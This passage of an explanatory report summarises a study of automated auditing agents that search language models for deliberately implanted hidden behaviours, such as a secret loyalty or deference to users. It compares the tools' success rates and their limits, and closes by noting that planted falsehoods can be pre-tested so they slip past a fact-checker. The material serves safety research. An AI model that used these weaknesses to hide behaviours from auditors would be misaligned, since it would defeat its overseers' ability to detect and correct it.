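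The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to offer ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each tool.

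| Extra tool | Runs in which the auditor found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model writes many prompts, and the model produces the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
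| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

With the best tool, the auditor missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. The test was also easier than a real audit because the auditor knew there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses. In practice, people would have to investigate every guess. All 56 models had been tampered with, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a normal model. On the other hand, 25,000 tokens is very little for a serious audit, and a more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have done better.

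Repeating the audit would help with some behaviours much more than others. Using only chat, the auditor found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, it did better on deference (41 runs) and worse on animal welfare (37 runs). The researchers think Petri's standard scenarios, many of which offer chances for high-stakes sabotage, were too narrow to reveal everything. Using both methods would cover more than repeating either one, but neither would reliably reveal a behaviour that appears only in situations nobody thought to test.

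Access to the models' internal activity helped less than might be expected. In the models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, the five tools that used it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. This weakens the case for auditing a system by reading a list of its features, but the test was narrow. The tool showed the auditor only the features that were active during 50 general questions, and the features related to a secret loyalty may not activate until a question touches on it.

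How often auditors found an implanted behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted it. Auditors using the best tool found it in 86.6% of runs for models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, and in 82.6% for those that had also learned from past confessions. The tool's gains were modest for models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also learned from past confessions. The documents stated the behaviour in words, whereas the conversations only demonstrated it. This suggests that auditors find something a model could state as a fact more easily than a habit it has practised, which supports the objection that a list of facts leaves out how a system uses them.

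Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could turn up good evidence without improving the auditing agent's final guesses. In some cases the agent rarely used the tool, in others it couldn't separate useful output from noise, and in others it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Testing a tool on its own can therefore overstate how much it will help an audit.

An automated fact-checker might do far better than these agents, because judging a stated fact is easier than finding a secret. Suppose that 10,000 of 10 million facts are false, and that the checker misses 1% of the false ones and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. It would miss 100 false facts and flag about 110,000 facts for people to check. At a minute each, checking those would take one person-year, compared with 93 person-years for all 10 million.

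The calculation treats the checker's mistakes as random. A checker that learned from much the same text as the system it checks would probably share many of its false beliefs, and would miss those every time. Deliberate falsehoods are even harder to catch, because whoever plants them can test them on the checker first and keep the ones that pass. Ten falsehoods chosen this way could all be among the 100 that get through.
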